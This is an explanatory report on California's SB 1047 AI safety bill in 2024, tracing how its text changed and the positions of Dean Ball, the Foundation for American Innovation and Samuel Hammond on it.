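# Dean Ball, Samuel Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation on California's SB 1047

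## The bill, its versions, and who was where in 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Frontier models are AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

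The fight over the bill did not follow party lines. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. This report is about the "tech right", the loose group of technologists, investors and policy writers on the American right who favour rapid technological progress. It focuses on whether two writers linked to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology think tank, disagreed about SB 1047, and if so over what. They are Dean Ball, who argued against the bill in 2024, and Samuel Hammond, an economist at FAI.

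The August 2024 version of SB 1047 was very different from the February version, and Ball changed employers between the two.

### From February to the Senate vote

The first version of Wiener's bill applied to "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale that no public model was known to have reached at the time. A model trained with less computation was also covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024. The bill included this second test because training methods improve, and a fixed threshold would eventually miss models just as capable as the ones Wiener had in mind.

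The bill's drafters worried that a model might have a "hazardous capability", the ability to make "critical harms" significantly easier to cause. These harms were mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or something of comparable severity. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably rule out such a capability. A developer that could certify this would be exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it would have to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol, and build in the means to shut the model down. A new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certifications and oversee the system.

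Under this design, a company would often have been certifying the limits of a model before it existed, and a false statement would have carried a criminal penalty. Much of the early criticism, including Ball's, grew out of this problem.

The shutdown duty posed a separate problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (People in the 2024 debate usually called them "open source".) A company can switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy on someone else's machine. Open-source developers feared that the early wording would require them to shut down those copies too.

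The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described the March version of the bill as a set of safeguards for developers and the companies that rent them computing power, along with a state oversight body and a public computing cluster. By mid-April legislators had amended the bill three times, according to the April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

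The Senate passed the bill on 21 May. By then a "limited duty exemption" had replaced the positive safety determination. A developer now had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model lacked a hazardous capability, whereas the February text had required it to exclude the possibility. The new test was somewhat softer but still demanding, and the rest of the structure was unchanged, including the two routes to coverage, the regulator and the perjury penalty. Critics of the February text therefore had little reason to withdraw their objections.

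### Anthropic's letter and the August text

The larger changes came in the Assembly, the lower house. Amendments over the summer dropped the performance test and added a cost threshold, so the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. This excluded most start-ups and university laboratories unless they spent heavily building on someone else's covered model.

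Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, then supplied much of the design for the last revision. In a July letter to the Assembly, it took a "support if amended" position. It objected mainly that the bill let the state enforce detailed safety rules before anything had gone wrong, when nobody knew which rules worked. Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would be liable. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division.

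On 15 August, Wiener announced amendments that adopted much of this. They removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law based on the precautions a sensible developer would take. The three texts differed mainly as follows.

| | February | May (Senate vote) | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
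| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Central test | Developer can reasonably rule out a hazardous capability | Developer can give reasonable assurance that there is none | Developer takes reasonable care against unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Perjury penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
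| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final version sent to Newsom, required a developer to adopt a written "safety and security protocol" before training began. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, how its tests allowed for later modification of the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release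 the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The shutdown duty now covered only models and copies under the developer's control, which addressed the most serious part of the open-weight complaint but not all of it. Developers still had to take reasonable care over "derivatives", including copies that other people had modified, until someone spent enough on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to become the responsible developer. The threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million.

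Anthropic's influence shows most clearly in the enforcement section, which leaned towards liability after the fact but kept some power to act beforehand. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated its risks. The main civil penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold. Courts could also award damages. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which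 the text did not make conditional on harm.

State oversight survived the removal of the Frontier Model Division. The new Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members. The governor would appoint five: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Legislative leaders would choose the other four. No member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The existing Government Operations Agency would write the rules, subject to the board's approval. From 2027 those rules could raise or lower the computing threshold, but the $100 million floor would change only with inflation.

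The bill also protected whistleblowers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which went to members for a June hearing, opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. Under the final text, an employee could take evidence of a violation, or of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the employer could not prevent this or retaliate. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It was one of the bill's broadest provisions because it also covered warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to apply to.

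Anthropic wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this. Supporters of the bill emphasized the letter, though it did not endorse the bill.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16. Some news reports give a different Assembly count, such as the 41 to 9 in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, but the roll call on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows 48 members voting yes. The lower number is probably an early tally, since Assembly members can add their votes after the first count. The Senate had to vote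 again because the text had changed, and on 29 August it agreed by 30 to 9. More senators opposed the bill than in May, although the amendments had made it milder.

Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where and how people used a system, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. These complaints conflict, since the first is that the bill covered too few models and the second is that it was too strict on the ones it did cover. A law that satisfied both would have regulated uses of AI or measured capabilities, rather than relying on the size of the training run.

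Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought California had no business with risks to national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. That put him at odds with opponents who wanted the federal government to settle the matter through preemption, in which a federal law overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. The bill's final text yielded to any federal law that preempted it, so Congress could have displaced it at any time. The legislature did not override the veto.

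### FAI, Ball and Hammond

FAI is a think tank that began in 2014 as the Lincoln Network, with the goal of connecting Silicon Valley with conservative and libertarian politics. It took its present name in 2023. Its stated aim is to develop technology, talent and ideas for a freer and more abundant future. It is unusually technical for a think tank on the American right, and works on AI, energy, national security and government reform.

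Hammond was FAI's senior economist throughout the fight over SB 1047 and later became its chief economist. Ball worked at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning policy institute at Stanford University, when he first wrote about the bill in February 2024. He then became a research fellow in the project on AI and progress at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. At some point he also became a nonresident senior fellow at FAI, a part-time affiliation. The Federation of American Scientists' undated profile *Dean Ball* lists him in both posts at once. The earliest dated biographies that mention FAI come from early 2025, so it is unclear whether the affiliation began in the last months of 2024.

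Ball published his critiques of the bill while he was at Hoover and then Mercatus. Any disagreement with Hammond in 2024 was between an FAI economist and a writer at another institution, and treating Ball's essays from that year as FAI's view is a mistake.

In 2025 Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser and helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On 11 August that year, FAI announced that he would "rejoin" it as a senior fellow (*Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow*, 2025). In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026), a large conservative think tank, also named him a visiting fellow.

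Ball now works at OpenAI. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* gave 6 July 2026 as his starting date, at the head of a new team called Strategic Futures. He kept a position at FAI, again as a nonresident senior fellow, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Hires Former Trump Adviser Dean Ball For AI Role* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but Ball took the job almost two years after the veto, so it is weak evidence of what motivated his essays.

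## Dean Ball's case against the bill

Dean Ball read SB 1047 on the evening its text came out in February 2024 and stayed up until one in the morning writing an attack on it, which he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, as *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. He liked Wiener's work on housing, and he warned readers that he was not a lawyer. He also stated his assumption that open-source AI is on balance good for both innovation and safety, and much of his argument depends on it. He continued to oppose the bill after several of the reasons he first gave no longer held.

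### The February article

Supporters said the bill would apply only to the largest companies, since only those with billions to spend could afford 10^26 operations. Ball replied that the bill's second test, which covered models with similar performance, reached much further. It included even a model that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "similar general capability", a phrase the bill did not define. Reaching a given level of performance also gets cheaper over time. Open-weight models had already matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at a small fraction of its size. If that trend continued, start-ups with modest budgets would reach the bill's performance level and become subject to the law.

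Ball then asked how any developer could rule out hazardous capabilities before training. He accepted that companies can roughly predict a future model's benchmark scores, but said they cannot predict every specific ability because some appear only during training. He also thought a model's capacity for harm depends partly on things its developer never sees.

Ball describes a hacker with poor English who tells a language model that they are the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and need all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link, forges the real director's address and sends it. Ball tried the request on GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested heavily for safety, and it wrote the email. Nothing in the request showed that it was part of an attack. Whether the email leads to disaster depends on how well the plant has secured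 its systems, and no developer can check that for every plant, hospital and power station.

The example works well against a demand for certainty, but less well against the bill's definition. A model had a hazardous capability only if a harm on the scale of $500 million would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. A hacker who needs one fluent email can get it from a friend or an older model. Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, returned to this clause in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (June 2024). They pointed out that an attacker may leave no record of what they asked the model. A jury might know that AI had played some part in an attack and still have to guess how much it had helped. This argument is stronger than the original because it concerns how a court would apply the test.

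Ball next claimed that whoever signed the safety certification would be guilty of perjury, a felony, if the model turned out to be dangerous, even if they had nothing to do with the harm.

Open-weight developers had the hardest task. Since other people can strip out an open model's safety features, its developer would have to vouch for the model and every later version. Without a certification, the developer would have to prevent people from using the model, or anything built from it, to cause a critical harm. Ball thought this made open release impossible and wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

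### The exchange with Mowshowitz

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, thought Ball had misread the bill. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (2024) considered the bill a good-faith effort with some loopholes, and his greater worry was that it was too weak. By his count, at most three existing models came near the threshold, none open-weight. The open-weight developers that might reach it were companies like Meta and the French firm Mistral, which he did not consider small start-ups.

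Ball answered in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he was writing about the future of the AI field. He said open models would catch up with GPT-4 as they had with GPT-3.5. He also objected to the pairing of Meta, which had more than 60,000 staff, with Mistral, which was less than a year old and probably had fewer than 50.

Mowshowitz had a stronger reply on this point, which Ball did not address. A developer could certify a model as safe if it was less capable than one already certified. Small companies a few years behind the leaders would therefore get an exemption easily, provided the leaders had certified their own models. If the leaders could not, the smaller companies would have had no certified model to compare theirs with, and Ball's worry would still have applied.

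Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about what a developer had to do before training. Mowshowitz called the early certification an "escape clause" because a developer that could not certify a model in advance could train it anyway and test it afterwards. Ball quoted the bill's list of what such a developer had to do first, including following all "covered guidance" from government, industry and outside experts. The developer could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained. Ball was right, because although certification was optional, a developer without it still had to start taking other precautions before training.

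Ball did concede a point to Mowshowitz on open models. Most of them are derivatives of existing models, and the bill placed the main duties on the original developer. Ball accepted this reading for the sake of argument. He wrote that he should have said the bill could outlaw new "open-source foundation models", the large models on which others build, and added "Mea culpa." The correction narrows his claim greatly, since few companies make such models. He replied that the freedom to modify open foundation models is of little use if nobody can release new ones.

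These arguments stemmed from a disagreement about how to read a law. Mowshowitz complained that critics always assume the state will enforce every word. Ball saw no other practical way to analyse a bill, and he distrusted leaving officials to choose when to enforce it. The law's effect would then depend on who those officials were, and he expected AI to become more political. He also thought start-ups might go bankrupt while courts worked out what the words meant.

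In *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (2024) still denied that the bill covered a model merely because someone used it to write phishing emails, but he later also found problems with the bill's drafting. The bill compared a harm with what a criminal could do without any covered model, so a developer might be blamed because a criminal had happened to choose its product over an equally useful one. He proposed comparing against other covered models known to be safe, which would have dealt with much of Ball's wastewater example. He also wanted a limit on how much extra training someone could add before the original developer stopped being responsible. The final bill included such a limit.

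### Would an honest mistake have been perjury?

Ball's perjury claim was the weakest part of his case. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) examined the same claim from the start-up investor Y Combinator and others, without naming Ball. California prosecutors must prove that a person accused of perjury wilfully stated something they knew to be false, so a developer who tested a model honestly and reached the wrong conclusion would not have committed perjury. Mowshowitz added that prosecutors bring only a few hundred perjury cases a year, almost always over blatant lies.

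Ball had raised this difficulty himself in his reply to Mowshowitz. He asked how an uncertain claim about the future could count as knowingly false testimony and conceded that the provision might not stand, but said he would still read the bill "as written". But California law as written requires a knowing lie, so a literal reading supports Brookings.

Ball kept using the argument anyway. In April the economics blog Marginal Revolution published *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), in which he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had had to guarantee, "with potential jail time on the line", that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. The word "guarantee" also overstated what the bill required. The test in the February text was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, and by the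 summer the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

A milder version of the worry is more plausible. Brookings acknowledged that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the perjury clause, and a cautious executive might refuse to sign even if a conviction was unlikely. The August amendments removed the clause, but Ball still opposed the bill.

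### The regulator and the missing standards

By the spring, Ball was talking less about particular clauses and more about the institution the bill would create, the Frontier Model Division. It was his main target in *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which he debated Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The division would be funded by fees and fines from AI companies, and Ball compared it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also charges the companies it oversees. He argued that a regulator that raises its own money can grow close to the industry that pays its salaries. The division would also be outside the yearly budget process, he said, so legislators could not easily shrink it if fears about AI faded. He expected professions threatened by AI,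 such as medicine and law, to use the division to keep competition out.

Calvin thought this exaggerated the division's power, since it would issue no licences and mostly receive certifications, and the Attorney General would enforce the law. Ball replied that a recent amendment let the division change the computing threshold. He expected it to lower the threshold over time, because companies constantly learn to do more with less computation. Calvin answered that the division could only issue guidance on this point, and that the drafters had considered letting it make binding rules but decided against it.

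Ball also thought scientists should study AI models and develop safety standards before legislators wrote those standards into law. He objected that SB 1047 required companies to be safe, and let the state sue them if it disliked the result, when nobody yet knew what good safety practice was. He compared regulating models to "regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". He preferred rules that targeted dangers more directly, and praised a new federal requirement that certain laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for known threats.

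Calvin said he would gladly spend five years working out the standards first, but a catastrophe might come sooner. Ball answered that nobody had made a convincing case for so short a timetable. Most of their disagreement was about how soon dangerous models might arrive. Someone who expects them within a year or two has good reason to accept a clumsy law instead of waiting for a better one, but waiting makes more sense if they are much further off.

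Ball did not claim that every model should be open. The host asked about a future open-weight model that could find unknown software flaws and whose safeguards anyone could remove. Ball said he would not want Meta to release it "tomorrow", and that he trusted shareholders and the company's concern for its reputation to prevent that. Calvin did not want public safety to depend on Mark Zuckerberg's mood.

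### After the August amendments

Ball had hoped that Anthropic's letter would lead to a compromise he could accept, but it did not. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that his main criticisms had hardly changed since February. He expected the regulator to be politicised and to lack enough expertise. He also argued that the bill still required compliance with safety standards that did not exist, and that its liability rules would make it very difficult to release the most capable future models openly.

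Ball thought the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name" in the new Board of Frontier Models, whose guidelines companies would treat as rules. He also thought the bill had lost Anthropic's central idea. He read the company's letter as proposing that a developer's liability depend largely on whether its safety plan was worse than those of its peers. In the final text, the plan was only one of several things a court would consider. Ball feared that this would amount in practice to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. That is an overstatement, because a court would still have had to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. But it is fair to say that companies could not have known in advance what a jury would think reasonable for such a new technology.

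Ball also objected that developers would have to show California's Attorney General their full safety plans, which might contain classified results from weapons-related testing done with the federal government. The board needed experts on nuclear and biological weapons, which suggested to him that the federal government should handle the whole subject. He also complained that people could already trick most models into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack. The final text largely addressed this complaint by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

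The Brookings analysis partly supports Ball on open models. It denied that the bill banned them, but accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this would have found it hard to argue that those safeguards were enough. Brookings added that existing negligence law might already create the same problem, in which case the bill would have changed less than Ball feared.

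Ball was more generous about the amendments in October, after the veto, in Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. He called publishing safety plans a good idea for the whole industry and said that comparing them would help show what reasonable care meant. He also corrected Rozenshtein, who had suggested that the shutdown duty still ruled out open models.

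In the August article, Ball also imagined a world in which AI was so dangerous that releasing it without government-mandated testing would be reckless, and in which a large company might do so anyway. He conceded that in that world, a bill like SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He did not believe that the world of 2024 was like that, and he thought legislators should act on known facts rather than predictions. He promised to change his mind if the evidence changed. His case against the final bill therefore depended more on his judgement of how dangerous AI was at the time than on the bill's wording.

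### Federal preemption and the responsible user

In their June article, Ball and Rozenshtein argued that Congress should instead stop states from regulating the development of AI models. They warned that California might struggle to hire the necessary experts and that different state laws could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. But they objected mainly on democratic grounds. They saw how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI as a question of values, and because most leading laboratories are in California, its legislature would be deciding that question for Americans who could not vote there.

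Ball and Rozenshtein distinguished between rules for AI models, rules for particular uses of AI (such as in schools or insurance), and rules for conduct, which apply whatever tool people use. They would have left states mostly free to regulate uses and conduct. For models, they said Congress could bar state laws that hinder the release of open-weight models, reserve technical standards for federal agencies, or limit the liability that states impose on developers. They did not rule out federal regulation of models, and they conceded that the lines between their categories would blur.

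In the July podcast *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), the constitutional scholar David Rubenstein doubted that Congress would ever pass such a law. He could imagine Congress replacing state rules with federal ones, but not removing state safety laws and leaving nothing in their place. Ball took the slow pace in Washington as a sign that legislators had heard the case for regulating models and had not been persuaded. Rubenstein's objection is serious for anyone who accepts that the risks are real, because preemption alone would have stopped states from addressing them without requiring the federal government to do so.

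Ball also helped draft a preemption bill with Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, and Van Lindberg. Chau described the bill in his newsletter, From the New World. It relied mainly on a "rebuttable presumption", which a court accepts until someone disproves it. If a person used a model to harm someone, the court would presume the user was responsible. The developer would bear or share the blame only if the user could show that the harm came from a failure of the model. States could still make their own laws on fraud, deepfakes and AI in medicine.

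Under this rule, the hacker in Ball's wastewater example would be liable and the company that made the model would not. That fits most people's sense of who did wrong. But the rule would give the plant little help if the hacker were abroad or penniless, and a hacker in hiding is unlikely to come to court to prove that the model was at fault. The rule suits ordinary misuse better than the rare disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

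### The o1 models and the transparency proposal

OpenAI released its o1 models in mid-September 2024, about two weeks before the veto, and Ball used them on the October podcast to argue against thresholds based on training computation. Until then, companies had improved their models mainly by making them bigger. Ball described o1 as essentially GPT-4 with a new ability to reason at length before answering, which took extra computing power for each question. It led the market on benchmarks, yet it did not appear to have used enough computation in training for SB 1047 to cover it. The smaller o1-mini also did very well in mathematics, and Ball thought it fell far below the threshold.

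This was good evidence that 10^26 operations was a poor proxy for capability. But it is hard to reconcile with Ball's February article, which attacked the clause that would have covered a model like o1, the one on similar performance at lower cost. He could hold both views because he objected to regulating models at all, and in the spring he had said that the difficulty of finding a good threshold was evidence for his position. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed another answer, which was to regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses.

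Ball was not entirely pleased with the veto either, because Newsom's message suggested that California might regulate how people use AI, and Ball feared separate rules for dentists, plumbers and builders. In a post-veto article summarized by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he was a board member, he called rules for every industrial use "obviously" premature. He preferred what he called conduct-based regulation, which starts from existing law and adds to it only where experience reveals a gap. He gave the example of malicious deepfakes, since existing law protected victims in some states but not in others. Rozenshtein disagreed, saying that rules for each profession were the only realistic future and that lawyers, for instance, must make sure AI has not invented the cases they cite.

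Ball wanted transparency for the most advanced models before any further regulation. He had held some version of this view from the start, and told Mowshowitz in February that he supported reporting requirements for frontier models. On the October podcast he said that parts of SB 1047, such as audits of companies' safety plans and whistleblower protections, might work as separate laws, preferably federal ones. He also promised a proposal written with a friend.

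The friend was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed with Ball about the bill. Their article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, appeared in TIME on 15 October 2024. They proposed that companies tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, and publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Companies would also publish their "safety cases", the reasoning behind their belief that a model will not cause a catastrophe. As a starting point for protecting whistleblowers, they recommended the protections in the final text of SB 1047, which they thought were close to ideal.

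Much of this overlaps with SB 1047, which Ball had spent eight months opposing. The bill would also have made companies publish safety plans and protected employees who raised concerns. The main difference was what the state could do with the information. Under the new proposal, outsiders could criticise a safety case, but no regulator would have to approve it, and the measures could be voluntary. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) appeared in TIME on 15 October, with a byline that still placed Ball at Mercatus. The Foundation for American Innovation's copy is dated the next day.

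## What FAI published and where Samuel Hammond stood

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) opposed SB 1047 while the bill was still in its stricter spring form. Its paper *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024) appeared on 29 May, eight days after the Senate vote. The paper made many of the same objections Ball was making at Mercatus, but FAI started from a friendlier position and wrote that the bill would have been "perfectly sensible" if it had only required testing and reporting for the very largest models, and only for the most severe risks.

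### The objections in the May post

FAI did not object to the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. It estimated that this was at least ten times what any deployed model had needed and that a training run of that size would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the threshold itself posed little risk to small companies. FAI objected to the bill's second test, which covered models with similar performance, because regulators would decide what "similar" meant. It asked legislators to delete that language.

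FAI also shared the open-source developers' fear of the shutdown duty. The wording made that fear reasonable, because the clause FAI quoted applied to computers in the possession of "a person" and didn't say the person had to be the developer. FAI added that a company liable for other people's modified versions would have good reason not to release an open model.

Like Ball, FAI objected to certifying a model's safety before training, but it also proposed a fix. Rules on cybersecurity and operations could apply before a large training run, but certification of a particular model should not be required until shortly before its release. Otherwise, FAI warned, the new Frontier Model Division could become a bottleneck for research.

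Like Ball, FAI disliked the plan to fund the division with industry fees. It also objected to a little-noticed rule that would have required providers of computing power to publish a uniform price schedule and banned "price discrimination" between customers. FAI compared this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It said the rule failed to account for the usefulness of prices that move with demand, and that computing was getting cheaper anyway.

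FAI praised only the whistleblower protections outright, calling them "good and sorely needed", but they did not change its verdict on the bill. Even if amendments could rescue the bill's best parts, FAI wanted those parts to come from Congress, so no change to a California bill could fully meet this objection.

### MafiaBoy and Microsoft

FAI's longest argument was about who should be responsible when someone misuses a model. Its example was MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who in 2000 flooded Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and other websites with traffic, taking some down for as long as five days. Estimates of the damage ranged from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, and the highest included the sites' lost business. The bill's $500 million threshold for a critical harm falls inside that range, so whether such an attack qualified could depend on how someone counted the losses.

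FAI thought it would have been "ludicrous" to prosecute Microsoft because MafiaBoy had used a personal computer. It also thought Microsoft should not have had to certify that nobody would commit a crime with a PC. By the same reasoning, if a hacker fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker, not Meta, should be held responsible for the damage.

The point about counting losses is a good one, but MafiaBoy is a poor example for SB 1047. He needed no AI, and the bill's definition of a hazardous capability covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The comparison with Microsoft also has a weakness, because a software company in 2000 had no practical way to make a PC refuse to take part in an attack, while an AI developer can test a model for dangerous skills and train it to refuse some requests. It is therefore fair to ask how much the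 developer should do, even if the hacker is the main culprit.

FAI had already argued that developers cannot prevent every misuse of a general tool because the danger depends on the setting. A model that describes a room to a blind person could also help a killer drone find its target. This argument holds for vision but may not hold for everything a model can do. Detailed help with a biological weapon, for example, has far fewer innocent uses. FAI did not claim otherwise. It expected "genuinely dangerous AI capabilities" to arrive and accepted that the law might sometimes restrict what developers could deploy or open-source, but it opposed the way SB 1047 assigned blame.

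### The post in the campaign against the bill

By August legislators had addressed much of FAI's list, including the similar-performance test and the wording of the shutdown duty. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, went through the amended text clause by clause in *Guide to SB 1047*. Legislators had also removed the pricing rule, and developers would run specific tests before deployment instead of before training, much as FAI had proposed. The new board could issue nonbinding guidance on preventing risks.

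FAI's complaint about liability still applied, but less strongly. A developer could still be responsible for what others did with its model, but only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The bill was also still state legislation. FAI does not appear to have published a new assessment of the August text, so its post is evidence only of what it thought in May.

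Opponents quoted the post without its concessions. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, listed FAI, a think tank, under "Industry Groups" on its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It quoted FAI's harshest line, about a "chillingly vague enforcement regime" that put American leadership in AI at risk, but left out the first half of the same sentence, where FAI allowed that there might be "a kernel of a good policy" in the bill.

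The page also quoted Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at FAI, who said that open-source developers would take on "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining of their models and would be at the mercy of regulators. This is the clearest criticism of the bill by a named member of FAI's staff. Ball also appeared on the page, making a comparison similar to FAI's. He said that holding a developer responsible for a phishing email was like prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang.

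FAI's podcast, The Dynamist, also hosted two opponents of the bill in *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024), which came out on the day of the Senate vote, though the show notes linked to an article by Mowshowitz for the other side.

But FAI did not join the main coalition letters. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics published a letter to Wiener and the legislature with ten signatories, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, but nobody from FAI. FAI was also not among the eight organisations that asked Newsom for a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). A separate *Open Letter* to Newsom had 228 signatures by mid-September, including a few duplicates. Chau and the AI researcher Yann LeCun signed it, but Hammond and Askonas did not.

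This is weak evidence, because Ball did not sign the open letter either, even though he had been attacking the bill since February.

### Hammond's views before the veto

FAI's website names no author for the May post. Hammond is an obvious candidate, since he was FAI's senior economist and wrote regularly about AI. FAI's profile, *Samuel Hammond*, lists only his recent articles, so it doesn't show whether he wrote the post. Without better evidence, the post shows that FAI opposed the May version, but not whether Hammond did.

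Hammond told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in *‘Taking A Sledgehammer’*, that the United States had fortunately resisted Europe's approach to AI, but that much of its AI industry was unfortunately in California, where state politics "aren't exactly friendly to conservatives". The article is undated, but the bills and negotiations it describes place it in late 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so the comment doesn't establish his position on the bill.

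Hammond set out his broader position in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, published in his newsletter, Second Best, in the spring of 2024. He thought that creating a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be "inherently dangerous and destabilizing", regardless of how hard it was to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended.

Much of the danger Hammond described would come through institutions. He expected the rapid spread of AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning to be enough to destabilise most American institutions. One reason is that legislators write laws assuming that officials will enforce them imperfectly. If AI makes strict enforcement easy, a tolerable law can become oppressive even though its text stays the same. Even under the best conditions, Hammond thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would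 probably bring state collapse or a change of regime.

He had discussed the same subject at length in an interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The Cognitive Revolution reposted the interview as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*.

Unusually for someone so worried, he wanted the government to use more AI and remove many of its own rules. He thought agencies would need "firmware-level" reforms to hiring, procurement, administrative procedure and their basic structure, and Congress would have to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt. He opposed adding procedures that would slow the government's adoption of AI, because he thought heavy regulation could itself be dangerous if it left the state too slow to cope.

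But Hammond made an exception for the companies building the most powerful systems. He wrote that, as a temporary measure, using computing thresholds to select those companies for safety tests and disclosures was "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets". He also denied that imposing such requirements on training runs costing more than $100 million would amount to regulatory capture or meaningfully keep out competitors. The training itself already cost far more than the tests would. Mowshowitz quoted several of Hammond's theses in a point-by-point reply, *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain’t One*.

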